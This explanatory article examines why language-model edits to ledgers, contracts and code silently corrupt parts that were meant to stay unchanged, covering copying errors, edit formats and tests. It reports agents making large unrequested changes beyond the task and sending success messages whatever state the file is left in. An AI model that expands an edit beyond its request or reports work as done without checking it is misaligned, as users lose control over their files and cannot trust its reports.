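# Why language-model edits to long documents and codebases go wrong unnoticed, and when generated tests can catch it

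## What does it mean to change one part of a file and leave the rest alone?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can edit existing files as well as write new ones. People give them contracts, reports, spreadsheets and source code, and ask for one change. Most of the file is already right, and they want everything else to stay the same. A model can make the change but damage another part of the file without producing an error message.

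Suppose a business owner keeps a ledger with 400 rows and four columns: date, payee, category and amount. The owner uploads the file and asks a model to rename the category "Travel" to "Transport". The category appears in 31 rows. The returned file has "Transport" in all 31, and the same 400 rows in the same order. But in row 212, the model has swapped two digits in the amount of a printing bill, changing it from 1,486.20 to 1,468.20. The file opens as usual and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

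The owner's request had two requirements, but the owner wrote down only the first, which was the change. Let C be the set of 31 cells, out of the ledger's 1,600, that the request covers, and let F(c) and G(c) be the content of cell c before and after the edit. The change requirement is that G(c) = "Transport" for every cell in C. The preservation requirement is that G(c) = F(c) for the 1,569 cells outside C. The returned ledger meets the first requirement, and it meets the second in all but one cell. That one cell leaves the accounts off by 18.00, even though over 99.9% of the cells outside C are unchanged.

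The boundary of C is not always obvious. If one of the payees is a firm named Lakeside Travel, replacing every "Travel" would also rename the firm, which the owner did not want. If a second sheet adds up every row labelled "Travel", its label has to change too or its total drops to zero, even though the owner never mentioned that sheet. "Everything else stays the same" is therefore a statement about what the file means and does, and only roughly about its characters. The difference between text and behaviour is even greater in software, where a programmer can rewrite every line of a function without changing what it does, or break it by changing one character.

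### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into the problem of specifying what should stay the same decades before language models existed. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, and Patrick Hayes first posed it as the frame problem in 1969. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs."

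The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which a logician writes two rules: after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Someone then takes a red object in the house, paints it blue, and moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden, but the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changes its colour. The logician can fix this by adding rules, known as frame axioms, that state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, nearly all of them too obvious to be worth writing.

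People instead rely on a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The default has exceptions that nobody can list in advance (moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour), which made it awkward to express in classical logic. Logicians have since found workable solutions to this technical problem.

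Programmers face the same difficulty whenever they write specifications, which state precisely what a piece of code must do. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) discusses it under its old name, the frame problem. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool for proving that Java programs meet their specifications, gives a current example. A program has two counters, and the specification of one procedure requires it to raise the first counter by one. The code does this and never changes the second counter. But OpenJML can't prove that the second counter is still zero afterwards, because the specification doesn't rule out a change to it.

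Adding "and the second counter is unchanged" would fix this case, but the method is impractical in general because a real program has far too many variables to list, and some are not visible from the procedure. In OpenJML, the programmer instead writes a frame condition, which lists the few memory locations that the procedure may alter, and the tool treats everything else as something the procedure must not change. Without a frame condition, the tool assumes that the procedure may have altered anything.

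A request to a language model almost never includes a frame condition. The owner of the ledger isn't used to writing one because a human bookkeeper wouldn't need it. Someone who retypes 31 cells by hand never touches the other 1,569. Listing every cell that should stay the same would be absurd, but the owner could add "change nothing else". Unlike a frame condition that OpenJML checks against the code, that instruction is only more text for the model to read, and nothing enforces it unless somebody builds a separate check.

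### How a model produces an edit

A language model works by continuing text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and represents every token as a number, so Willison's fragment becomes a list of six numbers. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

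The same request can therefore produce different files. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even at zero, the models companies offer over the internet do not reliably give identical answers. If an owner tries the rename once and gets a perfect ledger, the next attempt may still contain errors.

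If the model returns the ledger as a complete new file, it produces row 212 in this way. The old row is part of its input, and the correct digits may well be by far the most probable ones, but the model writes the amount again instead of using a copy command.

A model by itself only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to open and save files. The harness gives the model tools, such as commands for reading a file, writing one or running a program, and carries out the model's requests to use them. The model and harness together make a coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's agent Codex runs. The harness adds its own instructions to the user's request and sends both to the model. The model responds with either a tool request or a closing message. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the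 result to the earlier text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message, and control returns to the user.

For the ledger, the model might read the file in the first round and write the edit in the second. The owner then sees a message like "I renamed Travel to Transport in 31 rows." In the loop that Bolin describes, this message signals that the work is over. The model samples its tokens as it does for everything else it writes, and the harness does not have to compare the message with the file before showing it. The owner could therefore see exactly the same message whether the edit left the ledger correct or damaged it.

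The model can edit a file by writing out the whole new version or by writing a patch, a description of the changes that the harness then applies to the old file. According to Aider's *Editing format*, a page in the manual of a coding tool, the whole-file form is the easiest for a model to use, but it takes many tokens and may limit how large a file the model can edit. A patch to the ledger needs only the 31 rows that change and a little text to locate them. When an edit touches most of a file, the locating text can make the patch longer than the file itself. The form also affects which mistakes are possible and whether they are visible.

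### Clean failures and silent failures

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three classes by comparing each action's actual effect with the effect it should have had. An action is a success if the two match.

A clean failure is an edit that the harness rejects or cannot apply. Suppose a patch lists a row's old text as "City Cabs, Travel, 38.00", but the row in the file ends in 38.50. The harness finds no match, leaves the file unchanged and returns an error. The agent can then reread the file and try again, so the mistake wastes some time and a few tokens.

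A silent failure is an edit that is applied incorrectly without raising an error. In Althoubi's example, an agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose contents have moved down by one line since the agent read it. The harness overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Without an error to trigger a retry, the agent keeps working with no sign that the file is wrong.

Althoubi's study examines what happens when software applies an edit, not whether the model chose the right change. The ledger error happened earlier, when the model wrote a wrong amount, which the harness then saved exactly as written. The result is the same for the owner, and the definition fits both cases because the edit took effect, the effect was wrong and no signal followed.

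The most common kind of unintended damage from a software change is a regression, which is behaviour that worked before the change and does not work after it. Some regressions crash the program and are hard to miss, but others only make it return a slightly different number.

### Tests, and where the right answer comes from

Programmers guard against regressions mainly by running tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and checks the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the parts of a test using a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A test of this function has an input (say, 1900), a program to run, an output (say, "false") and a test oracle, which determines whether that output is correct.

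The term "oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The calendar rules supply the right answers for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers ready, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. This matters a great deal for edits, because a check that expects the wrong value looks just like one that expects the right value. A check on row 212 exposes the damage if it expects 1,486.20, taken from the old ledger, but passes if it expects 1,468.20, taken from the returned ledger.

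When a file is edited, some right answers are supposed to change. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) therefore ties the oracle, which gives the expected result of a test, to a revision, meaning one version of the code. Suppose the business has a program that reports the total for each category and accepts only category names on a fixed list. Asking for "Transport" should produce an error before the rename and a total afterwards. Asking for "Rent" should give the same figure both times.

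People who grade coding agents use this difference to test the two halves of a request separately. They take a real change that human developers made to a project and run the project's tests on the code before and after it. Tests that fail before the change and pass after it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check the change requirement, as the "Transport" query does. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check the preservation requirement, as the "Rent" query does. The graders then give the agent the old code and a description of the task, and run both groups of tests on the code it produces. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with hidden tests written for each task. The agent never sees these tests, so it cannot shape its code to fit them.

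*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a benchmark of this kind, takes pass-to-pass results to demonstrate that a patch "does not break unrelated functionality," but they show this only for functionality that the tests exercise. Fail-to-pass tests check a change that someone has specified. The preservation requirement covers everything else in the project, and the pass-to-pass tests sample only the parts that earlier programmers thought worth testing. If no test adds up the printing bills, an edit can corrupt them and still pass every test.

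A test that used to pass may also fail because the new request deliberately changed the behaviour it checks. For example, a test that expects an error for "Transport" should fail after the rename, and counting that failure as a regression would mark a correct edit as wrong. Pan and colleagues deal with this by retiring a test once the developers have intentionally changed the behaviour it covers in a later edit.

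### When nobody reads the change

All of this would matter less if someone read every edit before accepting it. Programmers usually review a change as a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. The diff of the ledger has 32 changed rows where the owner expects 31. A careful reader would find the extra one, though perhaps not on the first pass, because the rows are nearly identical.

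A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and Althoubi argues that a human cannot audit every action of a fast agent. Someone who stops reading the diffs sees only the closing message and the test results. The agent can still recover from a clean failure, because it receives the error and can try again without a human watching. But a silent failure returns no error, and the only person who might have caught it is no longer reading the diffs.

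The error also gets harder to catch with time. Pan and colleagues point out that each change an agent makes becomes the starting point of its next task. Once the owner has saved the returned ledger and asked for another edit, 1,468.20 is the old value of row 212, and a comparison with the previous version will show no change in that row.

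## Why does a model alter text it was not asked to touch?

When a model returns the ledger as a complete new file, it predicts all 400 rows again, including the 369 that the owner wanted left alone, and it can make an error at each token it repeats. Robinson (2026) notes in *Causal Edit Serialization* that revising a text this way "re-emits unchanged text".

Besides introducing copying errors, a model may cause damage by rewriting a passage to improve it when nobody asked, or by making the right change in one place and missing another that depended on the old version.

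### Copying by prediction

A model's probabilities come from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has just written "1," in row 212, and the old ledger continues with "486". That token should get by far the highest score, but "468" gets a score too. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures the margin, which is the right token's score minus the score of its strongest rival. The copy is safe when the margin is large. If the margin is near zero, the random draw may well pick the rival, and if it is negative, the rival is the most probable token.

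The model also has to find "486" among thousands of tokens of input. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two methods that could do this. The model could use position, taking the 5,000th token of the copy from the 5,000th token of the original. Or it could use context, finding where the last few tokens of the copy appear in the original and writing the token that follows them there.

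Locating the source token by its position would always give the right answer, but this is hard to learn because the distance back to the token depends on the length of the text, which differs from file to file. Matching the context is easier to learn but fails when the same run of tokens occurs twice. For example, if two rows of the ledger contain "City Cabs, Travel, 38", followed by .00 in one and .50 in the other, a short match fits both rows.

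Wen and colleagues conclude that models use both position and context to copy text. They trained small models to copy strings made of two symbols and examined which earlier tokens influenced each prediction. Part of the pattern was consistent with copying by position and part with copying by context. In a failed copy, the model's final layer drew on the correct source tokens but also on wrong ones nearby.

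### How a tiny error rate adds up

If a model has the same chance p of getting each token wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that it copies n tokens perfectly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the document has 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words. The rate is an assumption to show the scale of the problem, not a measurement.

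| What the model writes | Tokens | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 200 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Twenty patches | 4,000 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| One full rewrite | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Twenty full rewrites | 400,000 | 4 | 98% |

A model that gets 99.999% of tokens right would therefore damage almost one in five of the documents it rewrote. It would need an error rate of about one token in 2 million to have a 99% chance of rewriting a document without damage. The patch is less likely to cause damage only because the model writes a hundredth as many tokens.

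### How well models copy in practice

Zhang and colleagues gave models a source text and told them to reproduce a particular passage exactly. The passages were contract clauses, evidence from scientific papers, snippets from Python projects, and random strings resembling security keys. One wrong character counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of passages that three small open models reproduced exactly at temperature zero, before and after extra training on the task.

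| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 → 90.1 | 68.3 → 84.8 | 54.2 → 97.4 | 53.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 → 96.5 | 77.2 → 94.5 | 80.4 → 97.8 | 67.2 → 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 → 98.6 | 41.4 → 92.4 | 96.1 → 99.6 | 42.8 → 98.0 |

Many of the failures behind the poor contract scores probably came from parts of the task other than copying. The models also had to find the requested clauses, stop at the right point and put the text into a structured data format. Extra training removed most of the failures. A model that rewrites a whole file doesn't have to work out where a passage ends.

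The random strings are closer to a column of amounts, because the meaning of the surrounding text gives no hint about the next character. Before extra training, the models got only 43% to 67% of the strings right, and the training barely helped the smallest model. More capable models also make errors when copying, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 56% of the contract passages.

Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro too, along with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to copy strings made up of two symbols and convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python format. There were 50 strings in each of five length bands, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens. Although all of this was well within the amount of text the models accept, every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

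In a further test, Wen and colleagues made 1,000-token strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens, then changed some of the tokens at random. The models copied fewer strings perfectly when more of the repetition was left intact.

These strings were deliberately repetitive, so they are harder to copy than most real files. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong token makes the whole string count as a failure. By the formula above, a model that copies half of all 1,000-token strings perfectly gets about 1 token in 1,400 wrong, some 70 times the rate in the worked example. Ordinary prose should be much easier to copy, and a ledger full of similar rows is probably somewhere in between. Wen and colleagues varied the length of the string but not the amount of unrelated text around it, so their results don't show how much an irrelevant attachment would add to the risk.

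### Why the formula is only a first approximation

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be miscopied, but Zhang and colleagues found that most correctly copied tokens had a large margin and that errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In one case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied the characters around it correctly.

The number of weak points therefore matters more than the length of the file. Suppose all the risk in a 20,000-token document lies in 100 amounts, each with a 1 in 500 chance of going wrong. A full rewrite still has an 18% chance of an error. A 200-token patch that includes ten of those amounts has a 2% chance, ten times what the formula gives, and a patch that includes none of them has no risk.

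The error rate per token can also rise with length. Wen and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At that length, it copied 99.6% of strings perfectly. With a constant error rate, it would have copied about 99.2% perfectly at twice the length, but it copied only 26.8%, and none at four times the length.

The researchers then trained a version that gave each token a row and column number, so that every token in the copy lined up with its source in the row above. This version copied 100% of the strings at twice the training length and 92% at four times that length. This supports their explanation that ordinary models fail because they cannot reliably copy by position. Both versions were much smaller than commercial models, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where a larger model would fail.

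Errors also depend on one another, because a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. If the model jumps from one ledger row to a similar one while copying, it may get several tokens wrong together. For the same average number of wrong tokens, this clustering means that fewer rewrites contain errors, but each of those contains more of them. If the average of 0.2 wrong tokens per rewrite came in bursts of ten, only 2% of rewrites would contain an error.

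The weak points in a file are mostly the same at each rewrite, so the errors are not independent. In the extreme case, every error occurs where a wrong token scores higher than the original. At temperature zero, the first rewrite would make all of these errors, and the next nineteen might add none, since the higher-scoring token is now the one in the file. If so, the chance of damage would stay at 18% instead of rising to 98%. In practice, each request is worded differently, which shifts the scores, so only measurements over many edits can show how fast damage builds up.

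### What temperature zero does and does not fix

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, so the model always picks a digit that has a probability of 99.9%. This doesn't help when the most likely token is wrong.

Most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues saw seem to be of that second kind. All the results in their table come from temperature zero, but Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they ran it at 0.7 with settings that discard very unlikely tokens. It reproduced 16% to 17% of the contract passages at 0.7, compared with 16% at zero. For papers the figures were 76% to 77% compared with 77%, and for code 80% to 81% compared with 80%.

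The answers of a commercial service still vary at temperature zero because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A token's score therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is.

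Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team replaced the routines responsible for the differences with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted the same approach.

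In newer work, batching changed a model's top-scoring token only when the two highest scores were close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, recorded a small model's top-scoring token at 32,640 steps, first with each text running alone and then in a batch of 32. The batch changed the top token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token probabilities, which vary negligibly near 0 or 1 and significantly between 0.2 and 0.8.

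The effect of batch size is also erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

Batching is therefore unlikely to change digits that have a wide margin. When an amount is already close to a tie, though, the load on the server can determine whether row 212 comes back right. A fully repeatable service would remove this variation, but if it got the amount wrong, it would return the same wrong amount every time the owner retried the request.

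Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove the near-ties through training. This reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Batching still changed some part of 38.1% of answers, down from 53.8% with the original model.

### Improvements that nobody requested

A model can also change text that would have been easy to copy. People often tidy up clumsy sentences in contracts and long expressions in programs while working on something else, so the model may give a tidied version a much higher probability than the original. Temperature zero doesn't prevent this, and the change can appear in a patch as well as in a full rewrite.

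A refactoring restructures code without changing its behaviour. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tangled refactorings, which are mixed into a patch meant for something else. In one project they cite, an agent was asked to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. In another, an agent was asked to raise a time limit in a test and added so much extra code that the developers told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

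Tian and colleagues measured how common this is using 128 bug reports and feature requests from Java projects, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. They examined 3,691 patches from three agent programs running twelve models, the newest from early 2025. A detection tool found at least one refactoring in 21.4% of the patches. The human developers who handled the same requests refactored in 36.7% of their patches and averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch, compared with 0.66 for the agents.

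Some fixes require refactoring, so these rates overstate how many refactorings were unwanted. In 10.7% of cases the agent refactored where the human developer had not, which is probably closer to the share that the task didn't need. But the tool only recognises known types of refactoring, so it would not count a reworded comment or an extra safety check.

The agents most often gave part of a long expression its own name, and often added a parameter to an existing function. Developers more often split a long function into smaller ones. The agents' patches contained 73 types of refactoring and the developers' 46, but that comparison means little because there were 3,691 agent patches and only 128 developer patches.

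Java patches that included a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than those that didn't, after adjusting for the task, model, agent program and patch size. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they passed the tests. Refactorings that altered whole functions were associated with much lower odds of compiling and of passing, while those that removed something were associated with higher odds of both. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the refactorings caused the failures.

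Tian and colleagues also built a tool, RefUntangle, to clean up such patches. It gives a language model the original request, the patch and a list of the patch's refactorings. The model labels each refactoring as necessary or unnecessary and as safe or unsafe. RefUntangle removes the unnecessary refactorings, repairs the necessary ones that are unsafe, and keeps the rest. A model then writes a new patch based on these decisions.

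In this role, DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 46% of the refactorings unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 58%. Tian and colleagues then ran the clean-up on the flagged patches that had not already solved the task. On average, the share that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%, and 2.8% of the patches then passed every test. In each of the two trials, six patches that had compiled stopped compiling.

The clean-up got many more patches to compile but solved few additional tasks. Part of the gain may not be due to refactoring, because the comparison was with the unrevised patches, and any second attempt by a newer model might have fixed some of them.

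Unrequested changes also appear when the model returns the whole file. In *LLM Code Customization with Visual Results*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2025) gave models the source code of drawings written in the TikZ language. The models had to return the complete file with a requested change, such as a third pair of wings on a bee. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the resulting drawings and judged 75 correct. Of the 225 failures, 19 contained the right change but also altered unrelated parts.

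The models made the requested change correctly in 94 drawings, but in 19 of those, or one in five, they also changed something else. Those 19 are only 6% of all the drawings, but most of the others never got the requested change right. The reviewer looked only at the image, so they would have missed any change in the code that didn't show in the drawing. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

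### Correct changes that break something elsewhere

Some of the failures Reux and colleagues found happened because models misread the scope of the request. When asked for a blue shark, models sometimes coloured every part of it blue. The opposite mistake was more common. In 41 drawings, the model carried out only part of the request, for example by removing a container but leaving its contents, compared with 19 cases of collateral change.

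A model that stops too early can damage a file without changing anything outside the request. For example, if it renames a category in a ledger but leaves the old label on the second sheet, that sheet's total will be wrong even though the model copied the sheet exactly.

Software is full of such dependencies, because every function has to fit the code that calls it. Tian and colleagues describe a case from Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data. The task required a method (a function that belongs to a class) to accept either two inputs, as it already did, or three. The developers kept the old version and added a second one with three inputs, as did the 22 agent patches that succeeded. One failed patch instead added the third input to the existing method. The program no longer compiled, because the class belongs to a family of classes whose shared rules require a version with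 two inputs, though the change looks reasonable within the method itself.

The Java compiler caught this mistake because it checks that such rules hold throughout a program, but it can't check what the values mean. If a function starts returning an amount in cents instead of euros, the code that calls it still compiles, but every total is a hundred times too large.

There is no good figure for how often agents miss a dependency. The closest is the share of refactorings that RefUntangle's models labelled necessary but unsafe, which includes cases where the agent changed a function without updating its callers. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 21.9% of refactorings this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 6.5%. These figures differ by a factor of three, so neither is very reliable, and both cover only refactorings.

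Part of the cause is that a model works only from the text in its input. An agent working on a large project opens only some of the files, and if it never opens the file that calls a function, nothing in its input shows that the caller exists. A model can also miss a dependency in a document it has read in full. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to raise the notice period in clause 4 of a contract from 30 days to 60, and clause 17 refers to "the 30-day period in clause 4". If the model edits only clause 4, a comparison of the two versions would show only the change the lawyer requested, but clause 17 would refer to a period that no longer exists.

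## How does the way an edit is delivered decide whether a mistake shows?

Copying errors, unrequested improvements and missed dependencies all arise while the model decides what the new text should be. The harness then puts that text into the file, and this step can go wrong even when the model has chosen the right change. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends largely on how the edit specifies where in the file it applies.

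### One change in five formats

Suppose the owner of the ledger also has a small program that returns the tax rate for each category:

```
1  def rate(category):
2      if category == "Books":
3          return 0.05
4      if category == "Transport":
5          return 0.10
6      return 0.20
```

The owner asks a coding agent to raise the rate for transport to 0.12. After the agent reads the file but before it sends its edit, a colleague adds a comment at the top, which moves every line down by one. An agent can also cause this shift itself by inserting a line and then using the old line numbers for its next edit.

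If the agent uses a line range, its edit is "replace line 5 with `return 0.12`". Line 5 is now the line that checks for transport, so the edit produces this:

```
1  # Tax rates
2  def rate(category):
3      if category == "Books":
4          return 0.05
5          return 0.12
6          return 0.10
7      return 0.20
```

A function stops at the first "return" it reaches, so lines 5 and 6 never run. The program runs without an error and still gives the right rate for books, but it now taxes transport at 0.20 because the check for transport is gone.

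A search-and-replace block contains the old text, `return 0.10`, and the new text. The harness finds the old text on line 6 and replaces it there, so the edit is made in the right place even though the line has shifted. If another function in the file also contains `return 0.10`, the harness has to either reject the edit or pick one of the matches, possibly the wrong one.

A unified diff, the format programmers use to exchange changes, marks old lines with a minus and new lines with a plus. It also includes a line number and some unchanged lines as context:

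```
@@ -4,3 +4,3 @@
     if category == "Transport":
-        return 0.10
+        return 0.12
     return 0.20
```

If the line number in a patch is out of date and the passage is now one line further down, a standard patch tool can still find it by comparing the patch's context lines with the file. A tool that relied on the line number alone would put the change in the wrong place.

The agent could also replace the function by name, writing a new version of all six lines for the harness to substitute for `rate`. The shift doesn't matter here either. But a file can contain two functions with the same name, for instance in different classes, and the harness may replace the wrong one.

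Finally, the agent could return the whole file. The new rate would be correct, but the colleague's comment would disappear because the agent worked from the older version. In a longer file, the model would also have to copy thousands of unchanged tokens, which the other formats don't require.

Search-and-replace blocks and unified diffs contain an anchor, a piece of old text that the harness can compare with the file. An edit that gives only a line number for its location has no anchor to check.

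### How often each format fails silently

Althoubi measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 real Python files. He fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, so he could tell a misplaced edit from a correct one without judging what the model had meant. He then wrote the edits in several formats and changed the files by re-indenting code or adding or removing lines above the target, which produced 23,040 trials.

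All the formats in the table below worked every time on an unchanged file. The table shows what happened after the file had changed. "Fuzzy" search accepts the most similar passage if it is similar enough, and a multi-part edit changes several places at once.

| Format | Applied correctly | Silent failure | Silent failure, multi-part edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
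| Search-and-replace, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, fuzzy | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

When a file had shifted by just one line, edits that specified line ranges corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Edits that replaced functions by name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some functions shared a name. Exact search and unified diffs also failed often, but always without corrupting the file.

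Fuzzy search gets much worse on multi-part edits because each part has a shorter anchor passage, which resembles more places in the file. It never rejected one of these edits, so every misplaced part went in without an error.

The zeros in the table also depend on the harness rejecting any anchor that matches more than one place. When Althoubi made the harness use the first match instead, exact search failed silently in 2.0% of trials, and search that ignored spacing failed silently in 2.3%.

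The risk of changing the wrong place can be higher in repetitive text. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, derived 97 search-and-replace edits from known correct results and applied each to the first match. Eleven changed the wrong place, all because the quoted text occurred more than once, even though no file had shifted. These errors affected 6 of the 31 edits to prose documents and 5 of the 66 edits to code. A ledger with two identical taxi fares would have the same problem.

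Althoubi's percentages measure how each edit format behaves when a file has changed between reading and editing, but not how often that happens. He made the changes artificially and tested only nine edits written by a real model. The pattern held in a separate Python project, where edits by line range failed silently in every trial and edits by fuzzy search did so in 2.5%.

### Refusing when unsure

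Althoubi's remedy is a program called Robust-Apply, which sits between the model and the file. It rejects anchors that are too short, then looks for an exact match, and then for a match that ignores spacing. It accepts either kind of match only if there is exactly one. Failing that, it scores how similar other passages are to the anchor, from 0 to 1, and accepts the best one only if it scores at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 more than the next best. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error.

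Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for fuzzy search. By these figures, it refuses about 20 valid edits for every silent error it prevents. That may still be worthwhile, since the agent can recover from a refusal.

Refusals are common in practice. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on real bug reports with an edit tool that requires an exact match. GPT-5's edits went through without a format error 93.4% of the time, and those of three other models 76% to 82% of the time. The researchers then gave the main model two smaller helper models, one to pick out the relevant code for it to read and one to write the edits from descriptions in plain words. With both helpers, 94% to 97% of edits went through, and GPT-5 solved 72.0% of the tasks instead of 69.9%. With only the edit-writing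 helper, GPT-5 solved 71.3%. The edit success rates count every edit that raised no error, so they would include any silent failures.

Looser matching may do little to reduce refusals when the file hasn't changed. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin recorded 134 edits by three models with a tool that could ignore stray spaces and differences in character encoding, but no edit used that feature. Of the 20 edits that failed, about 11 quoted text that was not in the file, and about 8 included line numbers in the quoted text. The test was small and didn't cover files that someone re-indents after the model reads them. Althoubi found that ignoring spacing helped a lot in that case.

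Coding agents handle edits in different ways. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük reports that Claude Code requires quoted text to match the file exactly and rejects it if it occurs more than once, while Gemini's tool adds some fuzzy matching of spaces. Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The edit tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match in turn. One of them looks for passages with the right first and last lines. If it finds several, the lines in between need a similarity of only 0.3.

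Some harnesses also refuse an edit if the model hasn't read the file. The tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does this, but it counts a file as read after each successful edit, so the model can edit again without rereading. That is reasonable for a tool that locates edits by searching for the old text, but it would be dangerous for one that uses line numbers. In another agent, OpenCode, the tool's description includes a warning that an edit without a prior read will fail, but *Harness Engineering* found no code that enforces this.

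Bölük proposed a format called hashline that makes line numbers checkable too. Each line the model reads comes with its number and a two- or three-character tag computed from its content, such as "5:f1". The edit has to repeat the tag. If line 5 now holds different text, its tag will almost always differ, and the harness rejects the edit. But identical lines have the same tag, so a shift from one closing bracket to another could go unnoticed.

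Bölük planted small bugs in JavaScript files and asked 16 models to fix them, with 180 tasks per run. Hashline matched or beat search-and-replace for most models. In nwyin's smaller test, with 20 tasks per language, hashline did worse than search-and-replace for all three models on Python, and neither format was clearly better on TypeScript or Rust. Both tests measured how many bugs the models fixed, so neither shows how many silent failures the tags prevented.

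### How the format affects the change itself

The safest format for the harness may be hard for the model to write. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to write edits in different formats. The table shows the average share of tasks each copy solved on five sets of Python exercises.

| Format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete code | 57.1% |
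| Whole function | 57.3% |
| Whole block, such as a loop | 56.0% |
| Text anchor with at least three context lines | 54.4% |
| Shortest unique text anchor | 45.7% |
| Line numbers with three context lines | 33.2% |
| Line numbers only | 14.1% |

Adding line numbers to the code the model read raised the last two rows to 37.7% and 31.1%, still far below the others. The tool that applied the numbered edits deliberately ignored the context lines. Almost all of the numbered edits applied without an error, but a linter, a program that scans code for obvious faults, then found extensive damage. Edits with text anchors often failed to apply because the model had quoted too little text to identify a single place. Althoubi found the same difference, but here the model made the mistakes itself and no file had shifted.

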